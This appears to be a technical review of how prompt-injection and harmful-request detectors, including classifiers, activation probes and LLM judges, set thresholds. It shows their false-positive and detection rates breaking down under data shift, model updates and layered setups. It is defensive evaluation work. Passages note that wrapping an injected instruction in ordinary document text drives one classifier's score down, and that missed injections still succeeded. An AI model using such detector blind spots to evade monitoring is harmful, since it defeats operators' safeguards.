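### Precision as attacks become rarer

At the selected thresholds, the precision of both fine-tuned detectors falls steeply as attacks become rarer:

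| Share of attacks in traffic | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 1% | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% | 3.8% |

These figures imply an FPR of about 1.3% for DeBERTa and 2.5% for DistilBERT, which are their rates on ordinary benign prompts. The fall in precision therefore occurs even without hard-benign prompts, which would lower precision further. If 2% of legitimate traffic resembled the public-corpus prompts, DeBERTa's overall FPR would be about 1.9%, and its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would drop from 7.0% to about 4.9%. If all legitimate traffic resembled them, its precision would be 0.3%.

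### How much depends on the targets

The hard-benign set is a stress test, and Shire and Kim warn against reading its FPRs as forecasts for ordinary traffic. They chose the two targets themselves and describe the 10% limit as a reference point, not a requirement for deployment. Different targets could change whether any threshold is acceptable.

An F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of at least 90.5%, even with no false positives. Some operators would accept lower recall. If a detector is one of several defences, DistilBERT's recall of 78.9% with an FPR of at most 5% on the full hard-benign set could be attractive, although that threshold would be hard to find without the labels.

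ProtectAI's detector came closer to the targets without any tuning. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 8.3% of the public-corpus prompts, which is within the limit, and had an F1 of 0.904 with a recall of 85.8%. Shire and Kim advise against comparing ready-made detectors with their own because the thresholds follow different rules, but anyone can check a single operating point against fixed targets. This result shows that it is possible to distinguish legitimate prompts in public collections from attacks. However, the same detector flagged 41.0% of the written prompts, so testing it on only one part of the hard-benign set would have been misleading.

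The detectors are probably worse than these results suggest. The attacks come from fixed collections, so no attacker revises a prompt after seeing a detector's response. GPT-4o-mini generated 39% of the test attacks by paraphrasing existing ones, and these are easier to catch. Without the generated prompts, the logistic regression had an F1 of 0.947 at a threshold of 0.5, already below the target. Adaptive attackers would lower recall further at any threshold, so a suitable threshold is even less likely to exist. All the prompts are also single messages in English.

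Whether a 10% FPR limit on hard-benign prompts is strict or generous depends on how common those prompts are. Suppose an operator has a total FPR budget of 1% and uses DeBERTa at the threshold with its lowest public-corpus FPR, 22.6%. Even if the detector flagged no other legitimate prompts, hard-benign prompts would use up the budget once they reached 4.4% of legitimate traffic. At an FPR of 10%, they would use it up at 10% of traffic. A general chat service might stay below either figure, but an assistant for people who write system prompts almost certainly wouldn't.

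## Thresholds applied to data they were not set on

A threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on one sample of legitimate inputs may not give 1% on another. The FPR depends only on the legitimate inputs and the TPR only on the attacks, so the two rates can change separately. If users start pasting source code into a chat service, the FPR may rise while the TPR stays the same. A new attack technique may lower the TPR without changing the FPR. Operators are much more likely to notice a rise in the FPR than a fall in the TPR, because missed attacks never appear in the log of flagged inputs.

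In an indirect injection, the attack is a document with an instruction planted in it, so a change in the documents can shift both the detection rate and the false positive rate.

### Thresholds frozen on clean prompts

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured both rates for three ready-made detectors: ProtectAI's classifier and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 legitimate prompts from deepset, a data set that also contains direct injections, and then applied the same threshold to four other data sets.

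Two of these sets consist of emails and tables from BIPIA, with an instruction appended to each attacked document. The "harmful" instructions insert scams or misinformation. The "hijack" instructions contain nothing harmful but change what the model does, for example by making it encode its answer in Base64. Another set mixes jailbreaks with ordinary prompts, and the last is NotInject. Each cell in the last three columns gives the FPR, then the TPR.

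| Data | Legitimate inputs, attacks | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 399, 263 | 1.0%, 45.2% | 1.0%, 46.8% | 1.0%, 16.3% |
| Indirect, harmful | 778, 60 | 39.7%, 35.0% | 14.5%, 78.3% | 2.7%, 10.0% |
| Indirect, hijack | 778, 150 | 39.7%, 30.7% | 14.5%, 30.7% | 2.7%, 3.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 398, 396 | 1.3%, 86.4% | 16.6%, 99.0% | 19.6%, 91.7% |
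| NotInject | 339, 0 | 46.0%, undefined | 19.2%, undefined | 13.0%, undefined |

Only four of the 399 deepset prompts reached each threshold, so the true FPR could be as high as about 2.3%. Sampling error might therefore explain the rises to 1.3% and 2.7%, but not those above 10%.

The two indirect sets share the same legitimate documents, so their FPRs are identical. Only the attacks differ, and they account for the drop in the 86M model's TPR from 78.3% to 30.7%. On jailbreaks, the same model has an excellent TPR but also flags one legitimate prompt in six.

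ProtectAI's classifier flagged a larger share of the clean documents than of the attacked ones. In a separate experiment, Biswas found that ordinary text around an instruction lowers this classifier's score. Harmlessly worded hijack instructions averaged 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. Length doesn't explain the drop, because the average was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction and 0.600 with meaningless padding of the same length. The effect of surrounding text explains the missed attacks, but not why so many clean documents scored high.

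All the indirect results come from one benchmark, and Biswas always put the instruction at the end. The inputs are short for emails and tables, with a median of 19 tokens, about the same as the direct prompts. Longer documents could give higher or lower rates.

Many of the missed attacks would have worked. About 41% of the indirect injections succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with no other defence, and the ones a detector missed succeeded about as often as the ones it caught.

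### Re-tuning the threshold

An operator who discovers an FPR of 14.5% or 39.7% can set a new threshold on the new documents. Biswas did this, again for an FPR of 1%, and found that the 86M model's high TPR on harmful instructions had depended on a high FPR. When the model's threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.013, its TPR fell from 78.3% to 31.7% on harmful instructions and from 30.7% to 4.0% on hijacks.

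The threshold for ProtectAI's classifier rose from 0.028 to 1.000, and the classifier caught one of 60 harmful instructions and one of 150 hijacks. Its scores for attacked and clean documents overlap so much that no threshold is useful. Setting the threshold on the hardest legitimate text available, as a cautious operator might, lowers detection everywhere else. With a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on NotInject, the classifier caught 4.6% of direct injections and 5.3% of jailbreaks.

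Biswas also tested an LLM judge, using the probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to "Yes" when asked whether an input contained an injection. With its threshold frozen in the same way, the judge caught 19.5% of the hijacks, but its FPR on the clean documents dropped to 0.1%. Its AUC was 0.909, compared with 0.424 for ProtectAI's classifier. The frozen threshold was too high for these documents, and a lower one would catch more attacks while keeping the FPR within 1%.

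Biswas concludes that the judge's only problem is its threshold. That goes further than the evidence, because a detector with an AUC of 0.909 can still have a low TPR at an FPR of 1%. The results for re-tuned thresholds don't include the judge, so they don't show how much re-tuning would improve it.

### What a pooled calibration error hides

A detector can have a low calibration error over all inputs and still give attacks low scores, so operators may wrongly take the low error as a sign that its scores are safe to act on. On the indirect set with harmful instructions, the 86M model's expected calibration error was 0.062 over all inputs, but Biswas's version of the measure was 0.907 on the attacks alone. Every input in the second calculation is an attack, so the figure is one minus the average score, which was 0.093.

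The pooled error is far below the 0.907 error on attacks because only 60 of the 838 inputs are attacks. Attacks contribute 0.072 × 0.907, or 0.065, to the pooled error, which would be about this size even if every clean document scored zero. If one input in a thousand were an attack, the same error on attacks would contribute only 0.0009. The pooled error gets smaller as attacks become rarer, even though the detector is no better at catching them.

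The attack-only figure isn't a calibration error in the usual sense, although Biswas describes the model as badly miscalibrated on attacks. A detector that gave every input a score of 0.072, the fraction of attacks in this set, would be perfectly calibrated. Its attack-only figure would still be 0.928, and it would be useless because no threshold could separate attacks from legitimate inputs. The pooled error is a valid measure of calibration, but it doesn't measure whether attacks score higher than legitimate inputs, which a threshold depends on.

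Biswas's main measure, severity, is the average of one minus the score over the attacks that a detector misses. It was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to estimate it. This is partly because the thresholds were low, since an attack that scores below 0.028 must contribute more than 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this but adds that the missed attacks scored below the thresholds by a factor of two to thirty on average. Most of them wouldn't look borderline, which matters for operators who send borderline scores to a human reviewer.

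### An FPR limit of 0.1% that became 6%

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, set a much stricter limit. Their detector, also called SALLIE, runs an input through a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and reads the activations at the last token. At each of several layers it finds the most similar stored examples and calculates what share of them are malicious. The score is the average share over the layers. For each model, Azov and colleagues chose the settings and threshold that missed the fewest validation attacks with an FPR of at most 0.1%. The results for text were:

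| Model | FPR in the test | TPR in validation | TPR in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 6.0% (36 of 600) | 96% | 76.8% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 0.5% (3 of 600) | 97% | 65.7% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.2% (1 of 600) | 74% | 39.9% |

Gemma's FPR was 60 times the limit, and the validation set was too large for sampling error to explain the gap. The limit allows 14 false positives among the 14,292 legitimate validation texts, which puts the 95% upper bound on the FPR at about 0.15%. That bound holds only for similar text, and more than 98% of the validation texts were exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The test texts came in equal numbers from reading-comprehension questions, Dolly's instructions and hotel reviews, on which Gemma's FPR was 7%, 11% and zero respectively.

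The attacks also changed, since all the text attacks in the validation set were jailbreaks and about two-thirds of those in the test set were prompt injections. This can't fully explain the lower TPRs, because with Phi the detector caught only 61% of the test jailbreaks, compared with 68% of the injections. Phi's FPR stayed low, so an operator watching false alarms would have had no sign that a third of attacks were getting through.

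SALLIE's results on images show that a detector can meet an FPR limit on validation data and still flag many legitimate test images. Azov and colleagues tested two configurations with Phi, and both met the 0.1% limit on 1,000 legitimate validation images. One then flagged 49 of 460 legitimate test images, while the other flagged none. The first had a threshold of 0.06, so it flagged an image if about six of the image's 88 nearest stored examples were malicious. The second had a threshold of 0.68.

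Other detectors did worse under the same rule. A perplexity filter flagged 33% of the legitimate test texts, while EEG-Defender and PIShield, which read activations as SALLIE does, flagged 77% and 100%. The comparison is a little unfair to these two because Azov and colleagues fitted them on the same validation data they used to set the thresholds. That probably made the two detectors' validation FPRs too low.

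### Rankings that change with the data and the FPR

Changing the data can also change which detector is best. Akinrele and Gowda trained detectors on one pool of prompts and tested them on three data sets from other sources. The broad set combines harmful requests with ordinary instructions, the hard-benign set combines injections with NotInject, and the standard set is a general injection benchmark. The table compares a classifier based on word frequencies with two fine-tuned language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Macro-F1 was calculated at the threshold fixed on validation data, and all figures are averages over three training runs.

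| Data | Detector | Macro-F1 | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Word frequencies | 0.496 | 11.1% | 27.8% | 40.1% |
| Broad | RoBERTa | 0.748 | 43.6% | 58.3% | 63.0% |
| Broad | DeBERTa | 0.753 | 33.7% | 52.2% | 58.5% |
| Hard-benign | Word frequencies | 0.808 | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
| Hard-benign | RoBERTa | 0.636 | 11.1% | 34.8% | 56.9% |
| Hard-benign | DeBERTa | 0.731 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
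| Standard | Word frequencies | 0.673 | 3.8% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| Standard | RoBERTa | 0.643 | 10.0% | 30.8% | 47.3% |
| Standard | DeBERTa | 0.637 | 9.8% | 29.3% | 45.4% |

On the hard-benign set, DeBERTa has the highest TPR at FPRs of 1% and 5%, but the word-frequency classifier has the highest TPR at 10% and the best macro-F1. An operator who accepts a 1% FPR would therefore choose a different detector from one who accepts 10%. The evidence for this reversal is weak, though, because DeBERTa's TPR on this set varied widely between runs.

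The TPR columns use thresholds set on the test data, so they show how well each detector could do with a well-placed threshold but don't test whether a threshold transfers. Even with a threshold set this way, DeBERTa catches only 9.8% of attacks in the standard set at an FPR of 1%. Much of the loss on new data therefore occurs because attack and benign scores overlap.

Macro-F1 depends on the frozen threshold. On the standard set, the word-frequency classifier has the highest macro-F1 of the three, even though it has the lowest AUC and the lowest TPR at every FPR in the table. The frozen thresholds for RoBERTa and DeBERTa probably transferred poorly to this data.

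Akinrele and Gowda also tested ProtectAI's classifier. At an FPR of 5%, it caught 33.3% of attacks in the standard set, more than any other detector in the table, but only one of 339 in the hard-benign set. This is consistent with Biswas's finding that the classifier flags nearly half of NotInject at a low threshold.

### One threshold for every data set

Tuning the threshold separately for each benchmark hides these problems. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) propose choosing one threshold and applying it to every data set. They are engineers at Constellation Network, which makes the Gate AI detector, so they are evaluating their own product. They combine 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks and choose the threshold with the best F1 at an overall FPR of at most 1%.

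This improves on separate tuning, but a detector can meet an overall limit and still have a high FPR on one benchmark. Goehausen and Sousa's figures imply that about 73% of the prompts are attacks. That leaves roughly 3,260 legitimate prompts, so a 1% limit allows 32 false positives. If all 32 came from a benchmark with 300 legitimate prompts, the FPR there would be nearly 11%. To check for this, Goehausen and Sousa find the threshold that each benchmark would need for a 1% FPR and measure the spread of these thresholds.

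Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* also reports the thresholds with the best F1 in five random splits of the data. They range from 0.20 to 0.65, which is hard to accept as the "tight clustering" the paper describes. F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, but every split draws on all 16 benchmarks, so the stable F1 is no evidence that the threshold would work on a new source. The same objection applies to the claim that the detector catches roughly 95 of every 100 injections at a 1% false positive rate, because the paper's main results come from a detector trained on other prompts from each benchmark.

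The paper is inconsistent about how the final threshold was chosen. One passage describes searching over the same predictions used for the main results, and another describes choosing the threshold on separate validation data. With about 3,260 legitimate prompts, the difference between the two methods should be small.

A leave-one-dataset-out test is harder to pass. The developer trains the detector on every data set except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each data set. *When Benchmarks Lie* proposes this method for probes on a model's activations, using 18 data sets that cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections and extraction attacks. Biswas describes concurrent research in which ordinary splits inflated AUC by several points compared with this method. In Goehausen and Sousa's version, the detector scored far below its average on one benchmark built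 around role-play.

The F1 reported for this test is a poor measure of whether a threshold transfers. F1 can't measure false alarms on a benchmark without attacks, such as NotInject, where a frozen threshold is especially likely to fail. A better test would set the threshold on all but one of the data sets and report the FPR and TPR on the one left out. Also reporting the TPR after re-tuning the threshold to a 1% FPR would show how much performance a better threshold could recover.

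Vendors publish results at different FPRs, so to compare their detector with a competitor's, Goehausen and Sousa move their own threshold on each data set until the FPRs match. They admit that this is "double-dipping", since they choose the threshold on the prompts they then score, and they don't claim a win when the competitor's result lies within their confidence interval. Where a competitor gives no FPR, they assume 1%, so those comparisons aren't really matched. Prompt Guard's published results vary enormously even at the same FPR, and matching can't remove the advantage of having trained on the same benchmarks.

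If the system knows whether a text came from a user, an email or a web page, the operator can set a separate threshold for each source on a sample of its legitimate text. This keeps the FPR within budget, but the operator still has to measure the TPR on the kinds of attacks likely to appear in each source. A threshold sweep over a fixed set of attacks can't measure how a detector performs against attackers who know it and adapt their prompts to evade it.

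## A threshold kept fixed while the model changes

An activation probe reads a language model's internal state, so replacing the model can make the probe lose its operating point even when the kinds of prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026), who also built *PIDS-Bench*, measured this effect by freezing a probe and its 1% FPR threshold, replacing the model, and scoring the same kinds of prompts again. They assume that some operators keep the same probe and threshold after a model update, but make no claim about any particular deployed system.

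### The probe, the updates and the splits

The probe detects harmful requests rather than prompt injections. It is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. Using only the old model, Shire and Kim fitted it on harmful and benign prompts from one of two safety data sets, Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix, and chose the layer with the best AUC on held-out prompts. They then set the threshold at the lowest score that at most 1% of a sample of benign prompts reached. They kept the probe's weights, layer and threshold the same after the update.

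They tested 16 updates between public models in two phases. The first phase covered seven updates. Six replaced a base model, which only continues text, with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions, and the seventh replaced the base model Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. They tested two of the seven on both data sets, which gives nine test cells. The second phase also has nine cells, one for each of nine further updates: four new versions of instruction-following models and five steps in the training that follows the base model.

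A threshold set for a 1% FPR on 1,000 benign prompts lies near the tenth-highest score, so it depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample. To average out this variation, Shire and Kim pooled 3,000 benign prompts in the first phase and 11,000 in the second. They randomly split the pool 1,000 times into one part that sets the threshold and another that measures the FPR. They also trained five versions of the probe for each cell, using different subsets of the same prompts.

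Shire and Kim registered 107 predictions in advance, as dated entries in their own repository. Of these, 69 held, 32 failed or found no support, and six had no verdict. Readers can see the list but have to ask for the server log that would confirm the dates. The counts of damaged cells below are descriptive and were not registered. Shire and Kim called a cell damaged if its FPR at least doubled or fell by half or more, and they set those limits after seeing the first scores.

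### Large changes in FPR with almost no change in AUC

In the first phase, the FPR at least doubled in eight of nine cells. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. These are the 11 damaged cells:

| Phase | Update | Data | FPR multiplied by | TPR before | TPR after | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral 7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | −0.006 |
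| 1 | Mistral 7B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% | 89.4% | −0.004 |
| 1 | Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | +0.001 |
| 1 | Llama 3 8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 42.0% | 54.1% | +0.005 |
| 1 | Llama 3 8B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6% | 79.8% | +0.005 |
| 1 | Llama 3.1 8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 41.1% | 53.5% | +0.004 |
| 1 | OLMo 2 7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 38.0% | 57.0% | +0.004 |
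| 1 | Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | Aegis | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.000 |
| 2 | Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | −0.004 |
| 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | −0.001 |
| 2 | OLMo 2 7B, base to first training step | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | +0.003 |

In the other seven cells, the FPR changed by a factor of between 0.78 and 1.58. The largest rise in any cell was from 1.01% to 15.12%, for Mistral on Aegis. (The factor of 17.4 is the average of the ratios in each split, so it differs from 15.12/1.01.) No cell's AUC changed by more than 0.0058.

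The probe caught more attacks in all ten cells where the FPR doubled, as it would have if an operator had lowered the threshold. For Mistral on Aegis, the TPR also doubled, but if one request in a thousand were harmful, precision would fall from about 3.8% to 0.5%. When Mistral Instruct went from v0.1 to v0.2, the probe lost half its detections, which an operator is much less likely to notice.

Four of the ten cells with a doubled FPR are borderline, because the middle 95% of their splits includes factors below two. Shire and Kim also tested whether each frozen threshold missed its 1% target by more after the update than it had before, when sampling was the only source of error. Among the seven updates tested on Aegis, only Mistral and Gemma passed this stricter test. The evidence for a large change is therefore good for those two updates and weaker for the rest of the first phase.

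A change of hardware doesn't explain the results. When Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of GPU, the FPR differed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer they tested.

### Why the two phases can't be compared

Turning a base model into an instruction-following one may do more damage than later updates do, but the phases also differ in how the model receives the prompt. In the first phase, both models received the bare text. In the second, instruction-following models received it inside their usual chat format, and the probe averaged only over the tokens of the user's message. The data and sample sizes differ too, and a rule registered in advance determined the updates only in the second phase.

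The chat format also affects comparisons within the second phase. The update from Llama 3 Instruct to Llama 3.1 Instruct adds a default system message, and the OLMo update goes from bare text to a chat format. These are the only two second-phase updates that doubled the FPR, so the format change could have caused either rise.

Where the probe reads the activations may also matter. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt. With these probes, the Llama update halved the FPR instead of doubling it, and no other update doubled it. They also selected new layers and probe settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reading position. The fall for Mistral Instruct appeared with both kinds of probe.

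### A shift in an invented distribution

A normal distribution shows how the FPR can change so much while the AUC stays the same. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives an FPR of 1%. Suppose attack scores have the same spread but a mean of 2. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the rates at the frozen threshold become:

| Change in every score | FPR | TPR | AUC |
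|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Up by 0.3 | 2.1% | 49% | 0.92 |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| Down by 1.3 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.92 |

After the scores rise by 1.3, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the benign mean, and about 15% of benign prompts reach it. The AUC can't change because it depends only on the order of the scores. These numbers are invented but close to the results for Mistral on Aegis, where the AUC was 0.917 before the update and the TPR rose from 39.6% to 79.1%.

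A rise of only 0.3 standard deviations doubles a 1% FPR. The same rise takes a 5% FPR to 8.9%, which is less than double. This matches Shire and Kim's results at a 5% target, where the FPR doubled in only five of the 18 cells. A looser target is no safer for the operator, though. In the invented example, the rise adds 1.1 percentage points of false positives at the 1% threshold and 3.9 points at the 5% threshold.

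### The two-moment model

Real updates can also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim's two-moment model allows for both changes. It takes the benign scores from before the update, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and gives them the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ measured after it:

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The modelled FPR is the share of these new scores at or above the frozen threshold. In the invented example, if the mean rises by 0.5 and the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.3, the threshold is (2.33 − 0.5)/1.3, or 1.41, standard deviations above the new mean, and the FPR is 8.0%. If only the mean changed, the FPR would be 3.4%.

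The model passed the test that Shire and Kim had registered for the second phase. They measured seven layers for each of the nine updates, and the modelled change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of the 63 cases (90.5%). A model that included only the shift in the mean was that close in 73.0% of cases.

That test was fairly easy, because the FPR hardly moved in 41 of the 63 cases (65%), and predicting no change would have succeeded in all of them. In the 22 cases where the FPR moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was close enough in 17, compared with nine for the shift alone. The first phase had many more changes this large, and the two-moment model was close enough in 103 of 120, compared with 32 for the shift alone, so the change in spread clearly matters.

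An operator can use the model to explain a change in FPR but not to forecast one, because it requires the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores after the update. With those scores, the operator can instead count how many reach the threshold.

Experiments with small, controlled updates give some idea of what moves the scores. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and on two sets of safety data. After 25 training steps on the safety set PKU-SafeRLHF, the FPR was off target by a factor of about ten, averaged over layers, compared with about 1.6 for Alpaca. Longer training didn't increase the error, contrary to a registered prediction.

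Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side of the probe that indicates harm. This would fit the rises after base-to-instruct updates, but they present it as an interpretation. Each combination of data and training length had only one training run.

### Checks after an update

Several studies have judged frozen probes by their AUC. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for four safety tasks on two models. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Checking AUC can therefore detect damage from an update. Duan also reports recall at a 1% FPR, but not the FPR that a frozen threshold would give after the update.

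In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes trained on four base models to models derived from them. On XSTest, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and Tsatsos concludes that operators can reuse such probes. This is reasonable if the probes only need to rank prompts well. But on a second set of prompts that sound harmful but aren't, the probes flagged 29% to 42%. Their default threshold doesn't target a specific FPR, so an operator who reused a probe would still have to set a threshold.

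Shire and Kim built their AUC check from two of Duan's criteria, a fall of at least 0.05 or an AUC below 0.70 after the update. It flags none of the 18 cells. To compare it with other checks, they used the first phase's probes at every second layer, which gives 156 cases. On an average split, about 103 of these were damaged. The three alternatives in the table use only stored benign prompts:

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
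|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1.9% | 100% |
| FPR estimated from the mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| FPR counted directly | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The estimate treats benign scores as normally distributed, calculates the share above the threshold before and after the update, and raises an alarm if that share at least doubles or falls by at least half. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the two sets of scores. It raises alarms for nearly half of the harmless updates because scores can change without many prompts crossing the threshold.

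The AUC check performed poorly because these updates hardly changed the ranking of prompts. Its 1.9% would probably be higher for updates like Duan's. The 156 cases come from only nine combinations of model update and data, so they are far from independent. Shire and Kim give no interval for the percentages.

Counting is the simplest check and did about as well as estimating, but the estimate is more useful when few prompts are available. With 200 stored prompts, only about two score above a 1% threshold, and the estimate separated damaged from undamaged cases better than the count did.

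Comparing the two models' activations is a poor substitute for either check. The FPR tripled from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, even though the similarity of their activations never fell below 0.993, where 1 means identical structure. Tsatsos likewise found that how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated didn't predict the change in AUC.

The checks on benign prompts don't measure the TPR. To measure it, the operator needs labelled attacks and can reuse the ones from the old model's tests.

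### Re-setting the threshold

The most direct repair is to score the stored benign prompts with the new model and set a new 1% threshold. In Shire and Kim's first phase, this brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cells. The repair needs no new labels and leaves the probe unchanged, but it depends on the stored prompts being trustworthy.

Setting a new threshold also removes the extra detections that came with the false alarms. For Mistral on Aegis, the TPR was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% at the frozen threshold and 35.1% at the new one. The final TPR is slightly below the original, so the update also made the probe somewhat worse at separating harmful from benign prompts at a 1% FPR. In most other cells, the TPR ended up close to or above its old value.

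A new threshold can't fully repair a loss of separation. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrates this with constructed scores. Shifting all the scores left the AUC unchanged but cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17–37%. Because the scores were constructed, these results don't show how often either problem occurs in real models.

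Individual new thresholds can also miss a 1% FPR even when the average is close to it, because each has sampling error. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) estimates that keeping a 1% FPR within a quarter of its value requires about 6,400 benign samples, far more than the 1,000 that Shire and Kim used.

Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, proposes recalibrating every new release of a detector so that its scores keep the same meaning. A calibrated score of 0.3 corresponds to an FPR of 1%, a score of 0.5 to 0.1%, and a score of 0.7 to 0.01%. Customers can then keep their thresholds when the vendor retrains the detector. In a test on 139,315 legitimate card payments, a threshold of 0.5 gave an FPR of 0.1005%. But Berlin tested only one fraud detector, on one split of the data, and didn't retrain it, so the test doesn't show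 how well the method works across releases or on text prompts.

Operators without stored benign prompts might use live traffic instead. Shire and Kim measured the share of unlabelled traffic above the old threshold, then set the new threshold so that the same share exceeded it after the update. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, harmful prompts made up most of the traffic above the new threshold, so the threshold was set too high. The FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target on the seven Aegis cells, and the TPR fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

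Another repair converts the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates, so the operator can keep the old probe and threshold. By Duan's AUC criteria, this repaired all 111 damaged probes that needed it. Shire and Kim tried two versions on their first-phase cells. The AUC stayed high with both, but the FPR at the frozen threshold still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells with one version and in six with the other. An operator who uses this repair still has to measure the FPR afterwards.

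## Systems with several thresholds

A perplexity filter catches gibberish suffixes but misses fluent jailbreaks, so an operator may want to add a semantic detector. The combined system's error rates depend on both detectors' thresholds, the rule that combines their decisions, and how often they make mistakes on the same inputs.

### Blocking on either detector or on both

Suppose detector A has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 60% at its threshold, detector B has an FPR of 2% and a TPR of 70%, and their errors are independent. If the system blocks when either detector fires, an attack gets through only when both miss it. That happens to 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of attacks, so the combined TPR is 88%. A legitimate prompt passes only if neither detector flags it, so the combined FPR is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%. If the system blocks only when both detectors fire, the FPR is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% and the TPR is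 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%.

Without independence, the two separate rates still set limits. The share of inputs that at least one detector flags can't be smaller than the larger rate or greater than the sum of the two. The share that both flag can't exceed the smaller rate, and it must be at least the sum minus 100%. Within these limits, the result depends on the correlation ρ between the detectors' errors. For miss rates m₁ and m₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that both detectors miss as

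m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The same formula works for false alarms. The table applies it to the example with a correlation of 0.4 for both kinds of error.

| Rule | Rate | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either fires | FPR | 2.98% | 2.42% | 2% to 3% |
| Block if either fires | TPR | 88% | 79% | 70% to 100% |
| Block only if both fire | FPR | 0.02% | 0.58% | 0% to 1% |
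| Block only if both fire | TPR | 42% | 51% | 30% to 60% |

Correlated false alarms are most harmful when the system requires both detectors to fire. The FPR is then 29 times as high as the value calculated by assuming independence. If one request in a thousand is an attack, precision falls from the calculated 68% to 8%, which is hardly better than the 5.7% for detector A alone.

Blocking on either detector gives an FPR of 2.98%, roughly three times detector A's. An operator should therefore also compare the 88% TPR with the TPR that each detector reaches alone when its threshold is lowered to give the same FPR.

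### How correlated the errors are

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often pairs of checks on AI agents' actions, such as shell commands, miss the same action. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were LLM judges. On 560 actions that a system should block, two of the judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation between their errors was 0.43. The patterns missed 13.4%, and 1.3% were missed by both the patterns and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

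This supports pairing detectors that work in different ways, though Yang's tests did not establish that the patterns and the judges err independently. Independence also helps little if one detector catches very little. The patterns had a 53% miss rate on actions involving cloud services, which they weren't written for. Adding patterns for cloud services cut their overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but the new patterns caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Lowering one detector's error rates may therefore not improve the system as a whole.

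Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an anomaly detector and a semantic detector on the same target model. The anomaly detector was a windowed perplexity filter with its threshold set to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. The semantic detector was an 8-billion-parameter guard model. On 100 harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, the filter blocked all 100 and the guard blocked 98. On 100 fluent jailbreaks, the filter blocked none and the guard blocked 96. Adding the filter to the guard would therefore catch two more suffix attacks and no more fluent jailbreaks, and it would add the filter's own false alarms.

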